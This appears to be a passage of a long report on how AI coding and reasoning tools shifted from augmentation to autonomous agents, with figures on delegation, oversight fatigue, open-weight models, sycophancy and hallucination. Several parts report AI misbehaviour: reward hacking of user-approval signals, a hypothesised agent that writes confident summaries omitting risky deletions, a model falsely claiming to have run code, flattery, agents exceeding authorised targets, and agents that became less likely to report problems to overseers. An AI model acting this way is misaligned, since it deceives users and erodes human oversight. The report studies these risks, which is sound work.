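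For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) replaced its seven-day samples with continuous ones, grouped Cowork with chat, and rated Claude's decision-making autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5. The main text gives no new overall share to compare with the earlier ones, but it compares products on the same kind of output, which is more useful here. People who write a blog post in chat or Cowork typically go through 13 rounds with Claude, while those who use Claude Code typically send one prompt. Claude's autonomy rating was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code on average, and about two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks.

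Cursor's figures show a much clearer shift. In March 2025 it had 2.5 Tab completion users for every agent user, and by early 2026 it had two agent users for every Tab user. If nobody used both, the agents' share of users would have risen from 29% to 67%. Many people surely do use both, so the ratio shows the direction of the change more reliably than its size. The ratio also measures how many people use each tool, not how much work they do with it. Cursor found that the most engaged 10% of its users accounted for nearly two thirds of all tokens, and most of the heaviest users run several agents at once.

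The latest broad figure comes from GitHub, where programmers submit changes to shared code as "pull requests". Agents wrote the first draft of 17% of them in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Agents drafted 110 million requests in September, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply that requests begun by people also rose, from about 90 million to perhaps 160 million, so agents were adding to people's work rather than just replacing it. People may still have edited the agents' drafts heavily before accepting them.

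### Four causes

Better models made delegation possible. A programmer who has to repair most of an agent's work saves little by delegating it, and that work now needs less repair. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). But how much people delegate depends on more than the model's ability. Among conversations that all used Sonnet models, Anthropic found that autonomy was 0.26 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, and concluded that the product probably matters more than the model. Some of that gap must come from people opening Claude Code because they already want to delegate.

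Pricing by the token gives sellers a reason to encourage delegation. A line completion uses few tokens, while a single prompt to Claude Code produces an average of about 2,400 words. Even within chat and Cowork, a work conversation that builds an app uses roughly 15 times as many tokens as one that produces an explanation. A company that charges by use earns more from the app, but one that charges a flat fee may lose money on it. Cursor's pricing falls between the two. In September 2026 it sold a $60 monthly plan with about three times the standard allowance and a $200 plan with about 20 times, and recommended them for daily and heavy users of agents, according to ChangeRadar's *Cursor*. Such plans let Cursor profit from agents, though they may be a response to demand for agents rather than a cause.

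Competition made it risky for companies not to build agents. In May 2025 Google launched Jules, and OpenAI reportedly agreed to buy Windsurf, a rival of Cursor (the deal later fell through). Cursor's annualized revenue had doubled to $200 million in the first three months of that year. Most of its customers had been individual developers paying $20 to $40 a month, according to Sacra, and they could leave at any time. A company in that position could hardly refuse to build agents on principle. Competitive pressure is the cause that should worry careful builders most, because it affects even those who would prefer to keep people involved.

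Finally, users want to save time. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, Anthropic found that 86% thought AI made them faster. Just over half hoped that in ten years AI would take over tedious work. But more than half also hoped to work with AI on things that felt meaningful, so wanting to delegate tedious work doesn't mean wanting to delegate everything. The respondents were fairly regular Claude users, and programmers and managers were heavily over-represented. Employers also drive some delegation. One Anthropic employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything.

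### Checking the prediction in *Cyborgism*

*Cyborgism* predicted that developers would train models on records of human steering, and Cursor has done something close to this with both its coding agent and Grok 4.5. The essay was also right that some steering would pass to the model. Anthropic used a classifier to identify the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The agent now makes most of the choices that a Copilot user made line by line in 2022. However, the study covered only interactive sessions, and people presumably decide less when an agent runs on a schedule.

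The cause that *Cyborgism* proposed is harder to confirm. Laboratories also train agents on tasks that software can score, which requires no record of human choices. Agents would probably have learned to handle execution even if no assistant had kept logs. A maker of a reasoning tool that refuses to record how its users steer the model may therefore slow this change only slightly, except perhaps in fields where software can't score the work.

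### The case against handing over control

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks to people grow as users give up control. It describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, the model chooses between paths, then which tools to use, then whether to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. The paper opposes developing systems that can do this beyond limits set in advance. Such a system could override human control, and a malicious outsider could hijack it to steal confidential information.

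They argue, in part, that errors accumulate. Suppose an agent gets each action right 99% of the time and never notices a mistake. It would finish 10 actions without error 90% of the time, but 100 actions only 37% of the time. Claude Code takes about 10 actions per prompt on average, and occasionally over 100. Real agents catch many of their mistakes, so their reliability falls more slowly.

The paper finds benefits as well as risks in autonomy, since an agent that needs less guidance can, for example, assist people in more ways. The paper favors semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, and this seems sensible for actions that nobody can undo. Its weak point is the definition of the top level. Ordinary coding agents already write and run new code, often with a person approving each command, so whether they belong at that level depends heavily on what counts as a limit set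 in advance. The evidence is also a qualitative review of research, products, surveys and news reports, and doesn't measure how fast risk rises from one level to the next.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, casts doubt on the semi-autonomous alternative. It argues that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance, so someone has to watch the agent while it works. That person is usually the user, who has their own task to finish and receives more plans, tool calls and permission requests than anyone could read carefully. According to the paper, the user eventually approves requests without much thought, gets less practice at the underlying task and becomes worse at spotting errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described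 this "irony of automation" in 1983, arguing that the better a machine is, the less prepared its operator is for the rare cases that need human intervention.

The paper adds a further step about training. Suppose an agent can describe a plan in full, including a risky deletion, or write a short, confident summary that omits the deletion. A tired user approves the summary more often. If the developer treats approvals as a sign of success, the next version will write more such summaries, and users will have even less reason to look closely. This is plausible because Cursor's agent learned to exploit flaws in a reward based partly on users' reactions.

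The paper describes this loop as a potential one and doesn't show it happening in a deployed product. Much of its other evidence comes from chatbots, essay writing and older kinds of automation. The most direct evidence concerns experienced developers, who tended to assume that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Those assumptions are often reasonable, but they fail in the cases where review matters.

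One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper responds that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they come. It also predicts that agents will improve too quickly for people to adjust. It accepts that better displays would help but argues that organizations also need rules about breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI.

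### What people do with the time

Defenders of delegation reply that it frees people for judgment. An analyst who no longer formats tables has more time to check whether the forecast is any good. Claude Code usage is consistent with this, because people kept most of the planning decisions. Expertise also still matters, as sessions with apparent novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or better.

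The most detailed evidence on how people who delegate to agents spend their time comes from Anthropic's staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 agents there worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In Claude sessions, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the share of staff's interactive sessions spent on managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Some of that increase reflects the company's growth, but meetings rose by 16% even among technical staff who manage nobody.

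Delegation freed people from some tasks and gave them others. People can exercise judgment in meetings, and hiring managers at Anthropic now put more weight on judgment. But keeping agents busy is different from thinking carefully about what they should do. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. People who delegate will either skip much of that reading or give up the time they saved.

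Some of the time also goes into additional work. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, an earlier study of the company's engineers, found that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 businesses that use Claude. These businesses described few layoffs but less hiring, and often got the most value by reorganizing roles around AI.

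Evidence on skills is mixed. In the survey of Claude users, people who delegated heavily were about as likely as others to say they were learning more, which is weak evidence against the fear that delegation stops people thinking. But these are self-reports, and Anthropic accepts that skills could still be eroding. In the earlier study, Anthropic found that some of its engineers worry about losing the deeper skills they need to criticize code. None of this research measured whether people who delegate make better decisions, so the defenders' reply remains plausible but unproven.

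### How long a product stays an augmentation product

In coding, the move from suggestion to delegation took about three years. GitHub released Copilot for general use in June 2022 and added a background agent in May 2025. Cursor appeared in 2023, and by early 2026 most of its users were using agents. A product that starts today may make this move faster, because its maker can connect it to a capable agent that already exists. Fields where people can't quickly check the result may move more slowly, since delegation saves less time there.

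Products usually keep their older features. Cursor still has Tab, and a programmer can use it all day without opening an agent. But the default changes, and that determines how most people work.

The ordinary chat window, which returns control to the user after every answer, has the best record of keeping people involved. On Claude.ai the augmented share was only four points lower in February 2026 than in early 2025, although the models had improved greatly. People choose chat for tasks they want to discuss, and much of the coding had moved elsewhere, so the chat window isn't the only reason the share held up. But the contrast between 13 rounds and one prompt for a blog post suggests that a builder can keep people involved, even with a very capable model, by keeping exchanges short and frequent. Feng and colleagues describe a stricter version at level 1, where the agent acts only when the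 user asks and the user makes choices such as which data source to trust.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest further features of this kind, such as making users record their own view before they see the AI's, or letting them decide whether to see the AI's answer at all. These would suit a forecasting or evidence-review tool well. But early evidence suggests that users dislike features that reduce over-reliance, so companies would be under pressure to drop them from commercial products.

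Company rules have a weaker record. Ought's plan to have people supervise each reasoning step is still visible in Elicit's editable reports, but Elicit now also lets other companies' agents run its searches. A flat price removes one motive to promote long agent runs, yet Anthropic's flat subscriptions cover a lot of agent use. An outside check might work better. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an independent body would state how an agent behaves and how much it involves its user. A company could still turn its assistant into an agent, but customers who had relied on the certificate would find out.

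## Building on a frontier API or on a specialised model

A company that keeps its product an aid to human judgement can pay to run it on a closed frontier model through an API. It can also download an open-weight model and run it as released or train it further for the task, or look for a model that a laboratory trained from the start to work with people. Critics who worry about funding mostly object to the API, so open and specialised models seem to avoid the problem.

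Fine-tuning means training a finished model further. The developer starts from the downloaded parameters, shows the model examples of the task or scores its attempts, and adjusts the parameters as a laboratory does in post-training. The parameters already encode language and many facts, so this takes far less data and computing than pretraining. LoRA, a common shortcut, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

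| Basis for the tool | Payment to frontier laboratories | Data that flows back | Cost to run | When a better general model comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier API | A fee for every token | None for training, under the usual business contract | The highest price per token, but no training bill | The maker can switch to it within days |
| Unmodified open-weight model | None directly | None, if the maker uses its own servers | Hosting, often at a fraction of frontier prices | The maker waits for the next open model |
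| Fine-tuned open-weight model | Often a one-off payment for training examples | None, unless the maker publishes its data | Sometimes under a cent a question, after a training run | The advantage may disappear until the maker repeats the training on a newer model |
| Model trained from the start for working with people | None, unless its developer is a frontier laboratory | Depends on the developer's terms | A full training programme, then hosting | The developer has to train again |

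### What Ergo saves and what it gives up

Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model from December 2026, is an example of the trade-off between cost and performance. Amazon (2026) tested it on software tasks from its own businesses that were kept out of the training data. Ergo completed 65.4% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85.3%. Ergo averaged $1.41 a task, a tenth of what Opus 5.5 cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

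Dividing cost by success rate gives about $2.16 per completed task for Ergo and $16.50 for Opus. These figures exclude the cost of finding out which attempts failed. Suppose a person checks every attempt, and a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. If a check costs $10, Ergo is still cheaper, at about $17 per completed task against $28 for Opus. The two models cost the same when a check costs about $40, or half an hour of an $80-an-hour reviewer's time. Checking a literature review properly can easily take longer than that, so a cheap model may make a reasoning tool more expensive overall.

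Ergo's disadvantage also depends on the type of work. On Amazon's test of very long tasks, it scored 20.5, against 72.6 for Claude Fable 5.2. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, it scored 86.2, slightly above Fable 5.2's 84.4 and below Opus 5.5's 90.8. The maker of a tool for analysts may therefore lose much less performance by not using a frontier model than the maker of an autonomous agent. But GDPval-AA barely distinguishes between the models. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 78.7 on it, even though it failed almost all of Amazon's software tasks.

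Ergo is free to download, but running it costs money. The smallest version takes up 626 GB, according to TrustList's *Ergo launch*, so it needs a server with several data-centre chips. Many small companies would instead use it through Amazon's cloud, at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. At those prices, the request that cost $1.13 on Opus 4.5 would cost about 22 cents.

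### Small models for scientific literature

A fine-tuned model can be far smaller than Ergo. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) built a literature assistant that searches 45 million open-access papers and passes the most relevant passages to a language model. The model drafts an answer, writes up to three comments on the draft, searches again if something is missing, revises the answer and checks its citations. The team ran the open model Llama 3.1 70B through this process many times and used the results to help fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, which has about a ninth as many parameters.

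They then tested several combinations on 100 computer science questions. An AI model graded the answers, mostly against lists of key points from experts.

| System | Correctness score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 41.9 | $0.0001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with paper search | 46.7 | $0.0001 |
| OpenScholar with the fine-tuned 8B model | 51.1 | $0.003 |
| GPT-4o alone | 45.0 | $0.006 |
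| GPT-4o with paper search | 52.4 | $0.01 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | $0.05 |

The small fine-tuned model beat GPT-4o only when GPT-4o was given no papers. With the full OpenScholar process, GPT-4o scored 6.6 points higher than the small model, though the small model cited its sources more accurately on these questions. In a separate comparison, 16 scientists preferred the small model's answers to expert-written ones 51% of the time, and preferred answers from OpenScholar with GPT-4o 70% of the time. The small model is therefore a good, cheap substitute, but a frontier model gained just as much from the OpenScholar process.

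Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced in February 2026 that the journal *Nature* had accepted the work on OpenScholar. General models had advanced by the time it was accepted. Turner (2026), in *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations*, points out that nobody had compared OpenScholar with models such as GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, which in his experience invent far fewer citations.

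A later project compares better with frontier products of its own time. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model, to search the web and write long research reports. They first trained it to imitate 16,000 worked examples from GPT-5, then used reinforcement learning with scoring criteria written by another OpenAI model. The criteria changed during training so that new ones could penalise tricks the model had found, such as copying passages word for word.

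DR Tulu's average score on four research benchmarks rose from 31.9 to 53.9 after imitation training, and to 65.6 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 64.9, and GPT-5 with search scored 65.8. On one of the benchmarks, DR Tulu cost $0.0019 per question, while Deep Research cost about $1.80.

The final training run took 27,000 GPU hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is $81,000, which the lower running cost would recover after about 45,000 questions. OpenScholar's public demonstration has handled twice that many, according to Turner. Salaries and failed experiments would add to the cost, but a literature tool with a steady audience could plausibly afford its own model.

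### Small models for forecasting

Forecasting suits fine-tuning because the right answers eventually become known. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used one model to turn about 248,000 news articles into questions and another to discard bad questions and remove hints about the answers. This left 52,183 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. They trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that combined accuracy with a version of the Brier score. Rewarding accuracy alone made the model badly calibrated, while using the Brier score alone discouraged it from exploring answers to hard questions.

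Chandak and colleagues report that the resulting model matches much larger closed models on events from May to August 2025. But a survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), notes that the model has not been tested in expert tournaments or with real money. The training questions also go out of date, because a newer base model's training data may already include the answers, though a developer can generate new questions automatically.

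The forecasting company Mantic fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that the model's score on a 2025 tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, just above Gemini 3 Pro. On this scale, answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, the gain was only 3 points. Mantic's best combination of five forecasts took two from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, so a company that wanted the most accurate forecasts would still be paying three frontier laboratories.

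In the most recent study, *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 2,113 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, letting it choose its own searches during training. On 265 new questions, its Brier score was 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. The difference in scores is too small to rank the two models. More importantly, answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.250, slightly better than every model in the comparison.

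These were hard questions, since Afifi and colleagues had excluded any whose market price implied a nearly certain outcome. Even so, the market prices scored 0.189, and models that could see those prices scored between 0.186 and 0.215. For a person who wants a good forecast, access to the market price mattered several times more than fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning did improve the small model's calibration, reducing the average gap between its stated confidence and the actual results from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points.

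### How Cursor left the frontier APIs

Cursor is the clearest commercial example of a company moving to its own model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor made Composer 2 by continuing to pretrain the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and then using reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own test, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and GPT-5.4 at 63.9. Its successor, Composer 2.5, costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of the price of Opus 4.6.

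Cursor had a business reason to do this, because it was buying models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with their coding products. But its independence from them did not reduce its part in frontier development, since it went on to help a rival laboratory, SpaceXAI, train Grok 4.5. The maker of a literature assistant could do the same, though it is unlikely to go that far.

### Laboratories that train for collaboration or prediction

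A model trained from scratch to work with people might avoid some of these compromises. But training from scratch is risky for a small developer because general models may soon match the result, as they did early on with BloombergGPT on financial tasks. Three newer organisations have broader aims.

Thinking Machines Lab, which wants AI that collaborates with people, has developed a voice system with two models. One listens and speaks in steps of 200 milliseconds, so that a person can interrupt it, while the other reasons and uses tools in the background. The system led other voice models on tests of interactivity but trailed OpenAI's strongest voice model on tests of intelligence. Quick responses may keep a person involved, but these tests don't measure whether the person reasons better. Thinking Machines also runs Tinker, the fine-tuning service that Mantic used, and customers can train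 agents with it too.

The company humans& says it wants to help workers instead of replacing them. It raised $480 million at a valuation of about $4.48 billion before it had a public product (Johnivan, 2026, *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers*). Its stated research interests include memory and understanding users, but also agents that coordinate with people and with other models (Trend Hunter, *Humans& Launches Long-Horizon Multi-Agent Models*). Work on long tasks and teams of agents could easily serve automation as well, and the benefit to workers is so far less well documented than the funding.

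LawZero differs most from the others because it aims to avoid agency altogether. Booth's *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched the non-profit in June 2025 to develop a "Scientist AI". This system is meant to understand the world without preferring one outcome to another. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical framework for a model that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals.

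The framework is theoretical. It can establish that a model would be safe under certain assumptions, but someone still has to train a model that meets those assumptions and is good enough for people to use. Even a successful Scientist AI could help agents, since a developer could put it in a loop that queries it for an action that would achieve a goal and then carries out that action. A forecasting tool would have little need for such a loop, so LawZero's approach would suit reasoning support well if it worked.

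### What remains after leaving the API

A company that runs an open model on its own servers stops paying for tokens and keeps its users' data away from the laboratories, but it is still tied to the development of agents. Amazon designed Ergo for software engineering and agents, and Moonshot launched Kimi K2.5 with a preview of an "Agent Swarm" (S&P Global, 2026).

Other developers can also turn open models into more capable agents. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained an open base model from Nvidia to work as an organisation, with a chief executive agent that could hire up to eight specialists. The agents shared the same parameters and communicated through a message board. On a test of advanced mathematical proofs, the organisation scored 39.0%, compared with 23.8% for a single agent. During training, the agents almost always refused to do harm themselves, but in two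 of three oversight scenarios they became less likely to report problems to people.

A literature assistant that downloads the same kind of model doesn't cause this work, but its adoption may reward the developer. Amazon's licence lets anyone run and modify Ergo without a fee, and Amazon earns money when customers host the model on its cloud. Amazon also invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing, so some of the savings could still support a frontier laboratory.

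Laboratories could lose much more income if many customers left at once than if one company did. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, one chief executive calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Lower revenue would leave closed laboratories with less to spend on training. But it would also give them a stronger reason to stay ahead of free models, and customers might spend their savings on running more agents, so the net effect on AI progress is hard to predict.

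For a single product, the quality of the model probably matters more than the money paid to the laboratory. On the invented scale used earlier, a customer paying a laboratory $68 million a year did about 0.05 points of harm in six months. Suppose the customer's tool did 10 points of good in that time. If a cheaper model made the tool 1% less useful, the loss would be 0.1 points, twice the harm avoided. A company should therefore leave the frontier API when another model serves its users about as well, or when the savings let it reach more users, but seldom just to withhold fees from the laboratory.

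What a company publishes may matter more than where it buys its model. Chandak and colleagues released their data, code and models, and found that the improvement in calibration carried over to other benchmarks. Agents need better calibration too, and their developers can use the same method. A company that pays to use Claude and publishes nothing could contribute less to general acceleration than a non-profit that publishes a good training method. But keeping the method private would prevent a small ministry or university from using it to build a forecasting tool it could not otherwise afford.

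## Whether products change what laboratories build and users expect

A company that stays on a frontier API may have some influence over what the laboratory builds next. Defenders of augmentation products expect the products' customers to push laboratories towards more reliable models, because someone weighing medical evidence needs true answers more than pleasant ones. They also expect good products to lead people to demand sources and candid statements of uncertainty from every AI system.

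### From a noticed error to a change in training

Customers can make models more reliable if they notice errors, compare suppliers and switch to the more accurate one, and if the laboratory they leave changes its training in response. In November 2025, Elicit tested how accurately Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro extracted answers from papers, and adopted Opus because it was more accurate. Few individuals would run such a test, and even a company that spends $10 million a year provides so little of Anthropic's revenue that the laboratory may hardly notice if it leaves.

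Laboratories pay attention to errors that users report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test for hallucinations, which are confident but false statements, using cases that users flagged, so the test leaves out errors that nobody notices.

Users who judge models by the errors they notice may even choose the worse one. Suppose model A makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers and model B makes 30. Users notice only 10 of A's errors, because they are fluent and fit what users expect, but notice 15 of B's, which are clumsier. These users will switch from B to A, and both laboratories will learn to avoid clumsy errors first.

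Even professionals with a lot to lose miss errors that are easy to check. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 American court cases with AI-invented citations, up from about 200 a year earlier. One court ordered lawyers to pay over $110,000 after they submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. Some of the increase must come from wider use of AI and closer scrutiny by courts. Still, a subtly wrong summary of a medical trial is much harder to catch than an invented case, which a lawyer can look up in a minute.

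### Tests that reward guessing

Buyers who can't run their own tests often rely on public ones, and most of those penalise a model for answering "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for a stranger's birthday. If it guesses, it has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, whereas "I don't know" always scores zero.

The research paper behind that article, also called *Why language models hallucinate*, makes the general argument that when a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which laboratories use to advertise coding agents.

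OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, illustrate the effect. Its older o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A buyer who compared only accuracy would choose o4-mini, which made almost three times as many errors.

The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 75%, the deduction is 3 points. A model that is 60% confident should then abstain, because answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. If it is 80% confident, it should answer, for an expected score of 0.2. With a target of 50%, the deduction is 1 point, and the SimpleQA results above would give o4-mini −51 points per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4.

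OpenAI argued that adding a few specialist tests would not be enough and that the main scoreboards had to change. One of them, the index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has changed somewhat. For version 4.0, the firm dropped three older benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The replacements included AA-Omniscience, which tests whether models answer factual questions correctly without hallucinating, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

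### When people prefer agreement

Sometimes users like an answer because it flatters them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that praised poor ideas and encouraged users' anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. Users in a trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had found its behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

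So users helped cause the problem through their ratings and helped end it through their complaints. The complaints worked because the flattery was crude enough for people to post examples and laugh at them. Milder flattery may bring a laboratory more business. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with their mistaken belief to a correct one. The models that laboratories train to predict human ratings sometimes scored such answers higher too.

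Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Participants rated flattering answers as higher in quality, trusted them more and were more willing to use the flattering model again. This counts against the claim that customers push laboratories towards honesty, because the less honest model would keep more customers. The result may not apply to evidence reviews, though, because a researcher whose conclusions will face hostile reviewers has a good reason to want the AI to find the weak points first.

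OpenAI encountered a similar preference in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter users less. So many users objected that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Some objected because they missed GPT-4o's warmth or were used to its style, so the protest is only weak evidence that users like flattery.

### Hallucination and calibration in 2026

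On AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The table compares pairs of models on this test and two others.

| Change of model | Measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking | Answers with a major error, on prompts like those in ChatGPT | 8.8% | 5.8% |
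| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Fable 5 | Dishonest code summaries | 65.2% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 92% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5 | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 36% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 63.6% | 72.6% |

Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, and Digital Applied (2026) reports Anthropic's figures for code summaries. The other figures come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* and a separate Artificial Analysis note on Fable 5.1 (2026).

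Astra's improvement is the most encouraging of these because its accuracy also rose by 4 points, so it didn't simply refuse more questions. The two Claude models got worse because they attempted more questions when they were unsure. Fable 5.1 changed less than the 9-point rise in its hallucination rate suggests. Out of 100 questions, it got about 1.8 more right than Fable 5 and about 1.8 more wrong. The rate rose by so much partly because it excludes correct answers.

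Buyers can now choose a model for its low hallucination rate. After Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from its test in October, Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4%, while Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68% (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 2026). But the test measures what a model remembers. A literature assistant gives the model papers to read, so its maker would learn more from a test like Elicit's.

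Progress hasn't been steady. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than earlier models, and o3 sometimes claimed to have run code it had no way to run, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*. GPT-5.1 Thinking also made major errors more often than GPT-5 Thinking, but GPT-5.2 improved on both. More recently, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 in hallucination and sycophancy.

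Several frontier models of 2026 make fewer confident false statements than their predecessors, but they may not be better calibrated. A model can cut its hallucination rate by declining more questions, even if its stated confidence is still a poor guide to whether it is right. Stated confidence was a poor guide for the agents Nadgir and colleagues tested. Reinforcement learning may also undo good calibration. *Why language models hallucinate* reprints results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

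### Reliability also sells agents

A laboratory could have improved these figures to please customers, to satisfy regulators or because its own researchers cared about them. The clearest link to customers is in OpenAI's sales pitch for Astra. *GPT-6 Astra* calls it the company's most aligned model and tells readers that "you can delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". In a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI evidently thinks reliability attracts customers, but the customers it has in mind want to delegate whole tasks.

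Those customers may also gain more from it. If a model's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, someone asking a single question will hardly notice, but an agent that needs a hundred correct actions in a row and never catches its own mistakes will succeed 90% of the time instead of 37%. Much of the demand is also still unmet. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks.

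Makers of reasoning tools who ask laboratories for models that make fewer errors are mostly asking for what buyers of agents already want. Their requests add little pressure, and such models may help agents at least as much as they help people.

Candid uncertainty is a better thing to ask for. A person who reads "I don't know" can consult a colleague, whereas an agent working overnight may have to stop. OpenAI points out that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. A laboratory could therefore make a model more candid without making it much more capable, though agents would still benefit somewhat by checking their work when their confidence is low.

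### Supervising the process or the outcome

Ought hoped to change how developers train AI, as well as how accurate it is. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts supervising each step, which Ought preferred, with training on final results. A developer could build a business adviser from outcomes by training a model on which past decisions made money, or from process by training it to imitate decisions that a person, helped by AI tools, judged sensible in advance. WebGPT falls between the two because it had separate search and quotation steps but learned search strategies that led to highly rated answers.

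In its theory of change, Ought argued that both approaches are hard to leave once adopted, but that the outcome-based one is much harder to leave. A developer who starts with understandable steps can nearly always raise the overall score by adjusting all the steps together. The steps then no longer make sense on their own, so they are hard to check or replace individually.

Ought's mechanism for keeping a system process-based is more fragile. One part of the system would propose changes and another would reject any that blurred the components' separate roles, even if they improved results. Vendrov, a commenter, asked why anyone maintaining such a system would keep that rule under strong pressure to improve results. He thought modularity was more promising, since many developers can specialise in separate parts and reuse each other's work. He also suggested that limited supervision time might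 be better spent specifying the desired outcome, because a system trained for a known outcome can be easier to predict than thousands of lines of human-written code.

### After laboratories began training on outcomes

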